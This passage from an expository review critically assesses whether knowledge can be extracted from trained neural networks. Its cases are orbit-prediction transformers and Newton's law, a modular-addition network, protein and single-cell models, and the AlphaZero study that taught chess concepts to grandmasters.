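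The researchers made 100 small data sets, each pairing 100 stretches of orbit with numbers calculated from the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. They then checked whether the copies gave similar answers for orbits in similar states. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a simple model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly. Unlike the oracle, the network often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

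A second test concerned force itself. Newton's law makes the force between two bodies

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One was

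F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula contains neither the distance nor the second mass, so doubling a planet's distance leaves the force unchanged, whereas under Newton's law it cuts the force to a quarter. The inner cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the outer cosine lies between 0.54 and 1, and the strongest force the formula allows is less than twice the weakest. The simulated planets orbited at 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun. For two planets of equal mass at those extremes, Newton's law gives forces that differ by a factor of (42/0.3)², or 19,600.

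Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation is probably that its predictions followed no compact law and the search was fitting noise. The five samples were random draws from one set of predictions, so if those predictions had followed any compact law, even a wrong one, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. Repeating the search on a fresh sample would therefore have exposed the problem even to someone who didn't know Newton's law, so the same check can be used when the law is unknown.

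The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search itself works. But the oracle had the advantage of being given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each noticeably moves the other. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force at least falls with distance, but at the wrong rate. Doubling the distance from r = 1 to r = 2 divides the force by 2.7, and doubling it from 10 to 20 divides the force by 22,000, whereas Newton's law divides it by 4 both times.

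Another of their experiments shows a limit of this test. They gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path around the sun and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the rest were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, but even these three could have stated Newton's law on request. So poor extrapolation shows that a model did not apply a law, but it does not show that the law is nowhere inside the model.

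The same study suggests that such networks may instead learn only what they need to make their predictions. Networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one.

### The same orbits with a different network

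Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to choices about its data and design, and got a different result by changing them. They first examined the rounding of positions into 7,000 numbered bins. A transformer given these bins starts without the information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and must learn it from the data. When they probed Vafa's released network, they found that it had learned the layout only roughly, so a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate position, the network could not calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

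They therefore fed in coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. This made its predictions more accurate than those of the best version with bins, but it did not produce Newton's force. To get that, they had to limit how many past positions the network could use. The table gives R², the share of variation that a probe could recover, where 1 is perfect.

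| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The reason lies in how motion works over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which in these simulations depends only on where the planet is. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. The second approach handles noise better, so the network that represented Newton's force internally was less accurate. A researcher who followed the usual practice of keeping the most accurate model would have discarded it.

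It is debatable whether the ellipse network failed. Kepler was right that planets move in ellipses, and this was a great discovery in 1609. Someone who knew neither law and extracted the ellipse from a network would have learned something important about planets, though not why they move that way.

Liu and colleagues' success also depended on knowing the answer. They tried a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Their simulated planets all orbited stars of the same mass, whereas the masses of Vafa's stars varied tenfold. Two positions are not enough to determine the acceleration when the star's mass is unknown, so the same window would not have suited Vafa's data. A probe can detect force only if someone thinks to look for it, a limitation they acknowledge.

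### Gravity from a network built for it

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already recovered Newton's law from real observations, using a network designed for the purpose. They used 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network took in the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body, and returned a force. The program applied an equal and opposite force to the other body, added up the forces on each body and divided the total by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted the small network and the numbers together until the accelerations matched the real ones.

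This design told the researchers where the force would be. The arrow had to play the part of a force, and the adjustable number had to play the part of a mass. They ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

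**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

This is Newton's law. The bold **r** is the displacement, which has length r, so the strength of the force falls as 1/r².

The estimated masses had an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error dropped to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. Distillation usually reduces accuracy, but here the true law was simple and the network had only approximated it. The worst estimates were for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons to reveal their pull, so better methods would not have helped much.

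Lemos and colleagues openly describe the physics they built into their program. It included Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third, that every force is paired with an equal and opposite one. It also assumed that physics is the same in every place and direction. The network had only to find how the force depends on mass and distance. That is a real discovery, but it is the last step of a theory whose earlier steps the researchers had supplied.

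### A network that learned to add on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the others. Much later in training, it abruptly began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed jump known as grokking. The researchers then worked out from its parameters and activations how it did the sums.

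The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. In an example small enough to do by hand, 5 + 4 equals 2 modulo 7, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

1. Each step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes an angle of 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The network stores each angle as its sine and cosine.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine. In this case (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. That is two steps round the circle.
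3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is highest where the angle is zero.

One circle gives the right answer by only a small margin, so the network does the same calculation on several circles, some with larger steps, and adds up the scores. This table shows the result for 5 + 4 with single and double steps.

| Answer c | Single steps | Double steps | Total |
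|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours with single steps alone, and its lead grows to 1.60 with both step sizes. The real network used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places out of 113.

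Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network performed markedly worse. When they kept the five and removed every other frequency, its loss (the measure of error used in training) fell by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise. They also replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with the formulas their account implied, and the loss rose by only 3%. This is about as strong as evidence for step 4 can be. Step 2 is easy here because anyone can check all 12,769 sums.

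The example also comes closer to real knowledge extraction than the gravity one, because the researchers knew the right answers to the sums but had not told the network how to find them. The trigonometry was centuries old, but finding it in the network was a surprise. Even so, a faithful explanation of the networks they trained is not a general account of how networks add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since explained how the circles arise from random starting values, at least in two-layer networks.

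### Why some networks learned the mechanism

Whether a network learns the mechanism seems to depend largely on whether it could do its training task well without it. Vafa's transformer could predict orbits without calculating forces, and the Othello networks could choose legal moves without tracking every square. The addition network needed the mechanism, because memorising the training pairs would not help it add the other 70% of pairs.

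Training also had to discourage memorising, because the memorised answers already scored perfectly on the training pairs. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, did this for Nanda's networks, which never stopped memorising without it or something similar. Lemos and colleagues discouraged memorising through the layout of their network, and Liu and colleagues through the short window. These results all fit Posner and colleagues' view that designers have to encourage explanatory structure during training.

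A constraint is more useful for discovery when the designer needs to know less of the answer to choose it. A window of two positions builds in a piece of Newton's theory, and the layout of Lemos's network builds in several. Weight decay favours compact solutions of any kind and requires no knowledge of trigonometry, so someone studying an unknown illness could use it just as well. But the evidence that such a general preference is enough comes from a very small network trained on a task with an exact and compact solution, and Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work to understand that network.

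### Binding sites in protein models

Biology has large databases of established facts, though no exact laws to recover. Protein language models learn by filling in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in millions of natural sequences, without labels for what any part of a protein does. Researchers can compare what the models have learned with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record features such as binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules.

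An early sign came from the models' attention patterns. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that some attention heads, the units that produce these patterns, directed up to 51% of their attention to binding sites, compared with a background rate of 4.8%. The review warns that this correlation does not prove that the models rely on those sites.

*InterPLM* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a protein model and compared them with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. It found many matches, including features for particular regions of a binding site. The control was a copy of the model with randomised parameters. Hundreds of the copy's features matched single amino acids, but none matched any of the Swiss-Prot concepts. The autoencoder and the list of concepts were the same in both cases, so the matches must come from what the model learned.

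Features from larger models also match more concepts, as one would expect if larger models learn more biology. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features from a model with 3 billion parameters matched 233 of 476 concepts, while those from a model with 8 million parameters matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. A feature matched a concept if it scored above 0.5 on a scale that penalises both missing instances of the concept and responding elsewhere.

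These results support steps 1 and 2. Proteins are a favourable case, perhaps because the knowledge biologists hoped to find also helps a model with its task. Evolution tends to preserve the parts of a protein that do its work, so recognising those parts helps the model guess a missing amino acid.

The evidence for step 4 is weaker. *RumiFold* (2026), which adds protein folding to a language model, matched 13.7% of its 16,384 features to Swiss-Prot, compared with 1.1% for an untrained control. It describes these labels as "descriptions and not causal tests", since nobody removed a feature to see what changed. The share of features that receive labels also depends heavily on the labelling method. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used GPT-5 to label another protein model's features, and all 16,384 received a description. The percentages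 are not directly comparable because the models differ, but a method that labels every feature cannot show which ones have no meaning.

Anything new would be among the features that match nothing in the database, but a test against known answers cannot show whether an unmatched feature is noise or an undiscovered motif, a short pattern with a particular function. Undiscovered motifs are likely to exist, since *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main curated collection of short motifs contains only about 350.

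### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT each learn from measurements of gene activity in about 30 million single cells, much as protein models learn from sequences. Geneformer learns to recover hidden genes from a list ranked by activity, as *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes. Biologists hoped to learn from these models which genes control which others, and some took a high attention score between two genes as a sign of control. Large experiments offer a good way to check this, because biologists have turned down one gene at a time and recorded which others changed.

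Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, used 280 of these interventions. For each one, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with the suppressed gene and evaluated the ranking by AUROC, which is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis for the ranking | AUROC |
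|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 |
| Simple correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| Three basic statistics about each gene, combined | 0.895 |
| The same statistics plus attention | 0.895 |

The third row counts most against attention. Its three statistics are a gene's average activity, how much that activity varies and how often the measurement misses it, none of which depends on which gene the biologists turned down. They identify genes whose activity changes easily whatever the cause, and adding attention to them did not improve the result. In another type of cell, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658, but the variability of each gene alone scored 0.866.

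Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory links, and found that the top-ranked heads mattered less to this task than heads chosen at random. In the preprint of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), switching off the top 50 heads left the score almost unchanged, at 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

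The knowledge might also have been somewhere in the model other than attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer's activations. About half matched known biology, such as cell division or DNA repair. Kendiukhov then compared ordinary cells with cells in which biologists had turned down one of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Some features usually responded to the change, but they matched the genes the factor is known to control in only three of the 48 cases. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of tissues raised this to five. The test was somewhat harsh, because the list of known targets is incomplete and an intervention changed only two or three features on average. Still, the best result was about 10%, below the 30% Kendiukhov had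 set as the mark for success.

Kendiukhov had a more favourable result in a later paper, *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (2026), which examined how close together the models place pairs of genes. In kidney cells, adding this information raised the AUROC for recognising known regulatory links from 0.505 to 0.627, with smaller gains in other tissues. The gain persisted when either the transcription factors or the target genes were absent from the training links, but almost disappeared when both were. The signal could therefore help biologists rank possible links around genes they already know something about, but it offers little when neither gene has known links.

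The models were trained on data from cells in which nobody had turned genes up or down, and such data seldom show which gene controls which. A network can fill in missing gene activity well from co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active together, without learning what controls them, much as Vafa's network could extend an orbit without learning the force behind it. Kendiukhov suggests including the effects of interventions in the training.

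### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In chess, the known answers are the concepts that players have named over centuries. AlphaZero trained without seeing any human games, so it must have learned any human concepts in its network on its own. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for these concepts at successive stages of training, and could read many of them accurately from the trained network's activations. According to a summary by Nanda and colleagues, many of the concepts appeared between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and AlphaZero rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

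The overlap gives some indirect support to the superiority assumption. A system that finds on its own much of what people know about chess is evidently learning about chess, and not just about quirks of its training. If it also plays better than any person, it may well have learned things about chess that people don't know, though the overlap doesn't show that it has.

Probes could not have shown it, because their labels have to come from a person or from a program that a person wrote. Every probe therefore tests for a concept in H, the set of concepts that people represent. If the probe succeeds, the concept is also in M, the set that the machine represents. If it fails, the concept may be one that only people have. Neither result gives any information about M − H, the concepts that only the machine represents, and testing more concepts from H doesn't change this.

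A partial match with human labels doesn't show whether the network knows more than people do. Suppose a probe for king safety agrees with the labels in most positions but not all. The network might have a better idea of king safety than people do, it might have a worse one, or the probe might be too simple to read it properly. The score is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to study the positions where the probe and the labels disagree, and could no longer assume that the labels are right.

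Comparing a sparse autoencoder's features with a database has the same limit. The autoencoder can find a direction that nobody has named, but the comparison counts only matches to names already in the database. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether they could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Schut and colleagues took up that question two years later, starting from AlphaZero's own play instead of a list of human concepts.

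## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A longer version appeared as a preprint in 2023. The experiments with known answers examined only the network, but this study also tests whether people can use what was extracted from it. It mainly addresses step 3, whether the concepts are new to people, and step 5, whether people can grasp and use them. Part of it also tests step 4, whether the method faithfully reports what the network computes.

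### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, information that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. They represent it as a vector v, a direction in the activations of one layer of the network. If z is the list of that layer's activations for a position, the score v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. The method assumes that the network stores concepts linearly, so it will miss any that the network stores differently.

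A probe would need positions that someone had labelled. To do without labels, the researchers used the choices that AlphaZero's search makes between lines of play. They assumed that something about the positions along the chosen line accounts for the choice. If so, those positions should score higher for some concept than the positions along a line that the search rejected. The method looks for the v that solves

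minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t steps along the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping that sum small sets most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

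Suppose a layer had only three activations, with these values along the two lines.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (5, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 2) |

Only the first activation is higher on the chosen line at every step. If the scores must differ by at least 2, the sparsest answer is v = (1, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 3, 4 and 5 and the rejected line 1, 2 and 3. The published formula doesn't include this minimum gap. Without one, v = 0 gives every position the same score, satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum, so the working version must have excluded it somehow.

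The layers that mattered in AlphaZero had 16,384 activations each. Comparing a ten-step line with rejected lines that branch off at five different points gives about 50 inequalities. With that many activations to combine, some vector will nearly always satisfy all 50, whether or not AlphaZero uses any such concept. Finding a vector is therefore weak evidence, and the study's conclusions depend on how the researchers checked and filtered the vectors.

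Schut and colleagues first tried the method on familiar concepts. On examples not used to find the vector, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for themes from a published set of strategic puzzles, and 76% for the terms that the Stockfish program uses to evaluate positions. For a random direction, they would hold about 50% of the time. The researchers also pushed the network's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme. AlphaZero then chose the right move in more of the puzzles on that theme, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had fitted best. This is good evidence for step 4, because it shows that the method can find directions the network uses. But the themes were familiar, so it doesn't show that the network uses any particular new vector.

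### The two filters

To look for new concepts, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final version and one from earlier in training chose different moves. The final version was 75 Elo rating points stronger, which means it would score about 61% against the earlier one. Anything that explained their disagreements was something AlphaZero had learned late, when it already played very well.

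Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The teachability filter, which involved teaching each concept to another network, was meant to keep those that gave useful information about new positions.

1. Find other positions where the vector satisfies the inequalities. Schut and colleagues call these prototypes.
2. Choose a student, which is an earlier version of AlphaZero. It has to be the latest saved version that picks the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
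3. Train the student on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities resemble those of the final version.
4. Test it on the remaining prototypes.

For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy improved much less on positions that involve the concept. The student trained on prototypes soon reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play. But it also did better than the copy on random positions, even though the copy had trained on such positions. Part of the benefit therefore came from the prototypes being instructive chess positions in general, rather than from the concept they shared.

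This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure for the rule for choosing a student, so many candidates may have dropped out because no saved version was weak enough on them to serve as the student, rather than because teaching failed.

The novelty filter compared each surviving vector with two sets of games, one by AlphaZero and one by grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both sets through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied, u₁, u₂ and so on. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is

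(error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

where each error is the squared distance between v and the best weighted sum of those directions. A vector passed if the score was positive for every k they tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had reached it.

Out of 1,000 candidate concepts, the teachability filter would leave 24, and the novelty filter would then leave 17 or 18. Nearly all the selection depends on whether a concept is useful to another version of AlphaZero. The aim is to find concepts that are new to people, but the novelty filter would remove only six or seven candidates.

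### How the study measured human knowledge

The same two sets of games supplied the main evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack. For 17,184 positions from each set, the researchers calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations span. They used this rank as a rough count of concepts.

| Where measured | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
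|---|---|---|---|
| Board as given to the network | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. This could be merely because AlphaZero reaches more varied positions. Schut and colleagues argue against that explanation by pointing out that AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank before the network processes them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rank of the raw board takes little account of how pieces combine. Two sets of positions can have the same pieces on the same squares overall and still contain very different combinations, which the later layers would detect.

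A bigger difficulty is that both columns describe AlphaZero's activations. The human column measures how AlphaZero's network responds to positions that grandmasters have reached, not what people understand. A grandmaster may fully understand a particular queen sacrifice but never get to play it because opponents see it coming, so the idea would not appear in the human games. Conversely, AlphaZero could reach an unfamiliar type of position through a series of familiar ideas.

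The filter is also biased toward passing candidates as new. The vectors come from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should describe them better than directions from human games, even if the ideas are old. A fairer test would run vectors for known human concepts, such as king safety, through the same filter and count how many it wrongly passed as new.

Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because judging novelty by eye is subjective, and because any description in words will make a new concept sound like the old ones it resembles. The grandmasters' comments are some independent evidence that the measure detects novelty. They called AlphaZero's moves "something new" and "not natural". However, a grandmaster who studied one quiet pawn move called it technically strong but still within the human perspective.

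### The teaching experiment

Schut and colleagues name the players in the preprint's acknowledgements as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but do not say who got which score. Kramnik had co-written *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, so at least one player already knew the program's style well.

Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, which varied between players. In Phase 1 they had two hours to choose a move in four puzzles per concept. In Phase 2 they had an hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, or at most five minutes per puzzle. In Phase 3 they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to Phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless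 the player's written comments gave wrong reasons for it.

The preprint reported that three players improved from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58% and from 25% to 42%, and the fourth from 38% to 44%. The 2025 version gives the counts behind these percentages. The last column below shows how each result would have changed if the player had solved one more puzzle before the teaching and one fewer after it.

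| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | With one puzzle changed in each phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12, then 4 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12, then 6 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12, then 4 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 16, then 6 of 15 |

Changing the results on two puzzles would erase the third player's improvement and turn the fourth player's into a decline. The fourth row also doesn't quite match the published percentages, since 7 of 15 is 47%, while the earlier 44% fits 7 of 16. That all four players improved is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would still have improved one time in 16.

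The combined results are more persuasive. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Over 13 concepts, that is an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The least spread-out whole-number changes that fit these counts and the total gain are five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1, which give a standard error of 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the teaching had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large in about one study in 50. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported error suggests.

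### A concept that one player seemed to learn

Schut and colleagues tested the concept they describe most fully on a grandmaster, who solved none of its four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3.

In one of the Phase 1 puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero put it on g5, let Black drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's king now has a weaker pawn shield. A few moves later, in one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White comes out better because Black's pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

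In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare an advance by the pawn in front of its own king. The advance gained space and opened lines that favoured White, though most players would leave that pawn where it was. The grandmaster had wanted to push a pawn on the other side of the board. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained what the queen move protected and prevented, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

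In the two puzzles that the grandmaster solved in Phase 3, the key moves were bishop moves. One forced an enemy rook into a passive position before White started play on the other side of the board, and the other stopped White from advancing a pawn.

It isn't obvious what these positions have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to help improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, which describes a good deal of strong chess. They also mapped which concepts tend to occur together, and this one was linked to the known concepts of space and recapture. But the map contained 29% of all possible links, so a link is only weak evidence of what a concept means. In the 2025 version, they concede that the common element may not be clear.

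The jump from none to two is also less striking than it looks. Before the teaching, the players solved a quarter of the puzzles overall. If every puzzle in both phases had that same chance of success, a score of 0 out of 4 followed by at least 2 out of 4 would occur for about one concept in 12 without any learning, so chance alone would produce about one such case among 13 concepts.

### A concept that another attempt failed to teach

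The preprint also describes a failure involving the concept of using extra space to keep up the pressure when behind in material. In one Phase 1 puzzle, White was already a pawn down, and the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near White's own king. The grandmaster understood the general plan but missed some details. In a Phase 3 puzzle, AlphaZero again passed up the chance to win back material and pushed a pawn up the side of the board to break up Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that held on to the extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed there.

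Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn the concept, and suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or require more examples. They attribute the error to a difference in priorities between human players and AlphaZero. People learn early to count material and get the king to safety, but AlphaZero gives both less weight than a grandmaster does.

The case also shows that a single answer is weak evidence of what a player has learned. If finding the move in Phase 3 suggests that the player has learned the concept, then finding it in Phase 1 should suggest that the player already knew it. But the Phase 1 puzzle was probably just easier. Random assignment keeps such differences from favouring either phase on average, but it can't reliably balance them with only four puzzles in each phase.

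### What else could explain the improvement

The players could have improved without learning any of the concepts. The researchers picked puzzles that even a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong, so the obvious move was rarely the answer. Anyone who studied a dozen solutions in Phase 2 would notice this and look harder for quiet, surprising moves in Phase 3.

A control group could have tested this explanation by studying ordinary AlphaZero positions, with solutions, before taking the same Phase 3 test. The researchers ran this comparison on their student networks and found that some of the gain was general, but they did not run it on people. They could have added a control without recruiting more grandmasters. The players studied different concepts, so each could have tried some of the test puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied.

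The missing comparison matters especially for knowledge extraction. In Phase 2 the players saw positions and lines of play, as anyone training with a chess engine does. The concept vectors were used only to choose and group the positions. If random positions from AlphaZero's games had taught the players as much, the interpretability work would have added nothing to their learning.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that the teaching may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They reply that elite players look for such moves anyway and should be less open to priming than weaker ones. That is reasonable, but these elite players missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in Phase 1, so a hint about what to look for could still have helped them.

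Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. The researchers checked its assessment of each position by having it play on against itself, and removed positions whose solutions are already known. Some puzzles still had several good answers, because requiring one clearly best move would have favoured short tactical puzzles over strategic ones. In one drawn position, AlphaZero made a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that this was the worst choice in practice, because other moves also held the draw and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. Learning to play AlphaZero's move there would raise a player's test score but might lead to fewer wins.

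The scoring may also have understated how much the players learned. Schut and colleagues noticed that in Phase 3 players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which was marked wrong. A finer measure would use a strong independent engine to judge how much each chosen move worsened the player's prospects, giving credit for good alternatives and penalising blunders more than near misses.

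The published 2025 version is more careful in places than the 2023 preprint. It says the results "suggest an improvement", where the preprint said they "show an improvement". It also adds that, with so few participants, the experiment is only a proof of concept and that statistical conclusions need a larger one. Its abstract still makes the stronger claim that the study shows machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. Other researchers can't repeat the search for concepts on AlphaZero, because DeepMind has not released the program or its games. They could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, and use the published puzzles to run the missing control with any strong players willing to take part.

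### An idea or a style

Schut's thesis, *How machine learning models encode knowledge*, presents the chess study as an application of its whole four-stage procedure, which ends by translating a concept for people, in this case through examples. That choice reflects Been Kim's approach to teaching, which draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. A concept found only in the machine might fall in that zone for a grandmaster but be out of reach for everyone else. Chess players are also used to learning from puzzles grouped by theme, so nobody had to put a previously unnamed concept into words.

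It is hard to tell what someone has learned from examples. Grace Huckins, a reporter who covers AI, discussed the experiment in *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, a book excerpt that MIT Technology Review published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Huckins thought the players' comments indicated some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves, but found it hard to judge how complete it was.

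The grandmasters' comments mostly explain single moves after the player has seen the answer. One grandmaster, for example, pointed out that the pawn on h6 would give White's pawns something to attack. That comment shows real understanding of one position, but grasping the concept would mean seeing why several different positions call for the same idea. The players did not know which positions the researchers had grouped together.

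The grandmasters may instead have picked up AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues note that it plays on both sides of the board, puts space and active pieces ahead of material, and doesn't rush to finish a winning game. A player could learn all of this from almost any dozen of its solutions. The style may well be worth learning, but much of it was already public. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had described AlphaZero's habits in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, based on its games, without looking inside the network.

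Better puzzles could test whether players had grasped the idea behind a move or had learned only that AlphaZero often makes surprising sacrifices. The queen sacrifice works when Black's pawn is on h6 and loses when it isn't. Players who had grasped the idea would sacrifice only when the pawn was on h6, while the others would be tempted in both positions. Asking players to sort unlabelled positions by concept, or to teach a concept to a colleague, would also show whether they had learned anything more definite than a feel for the program's play.

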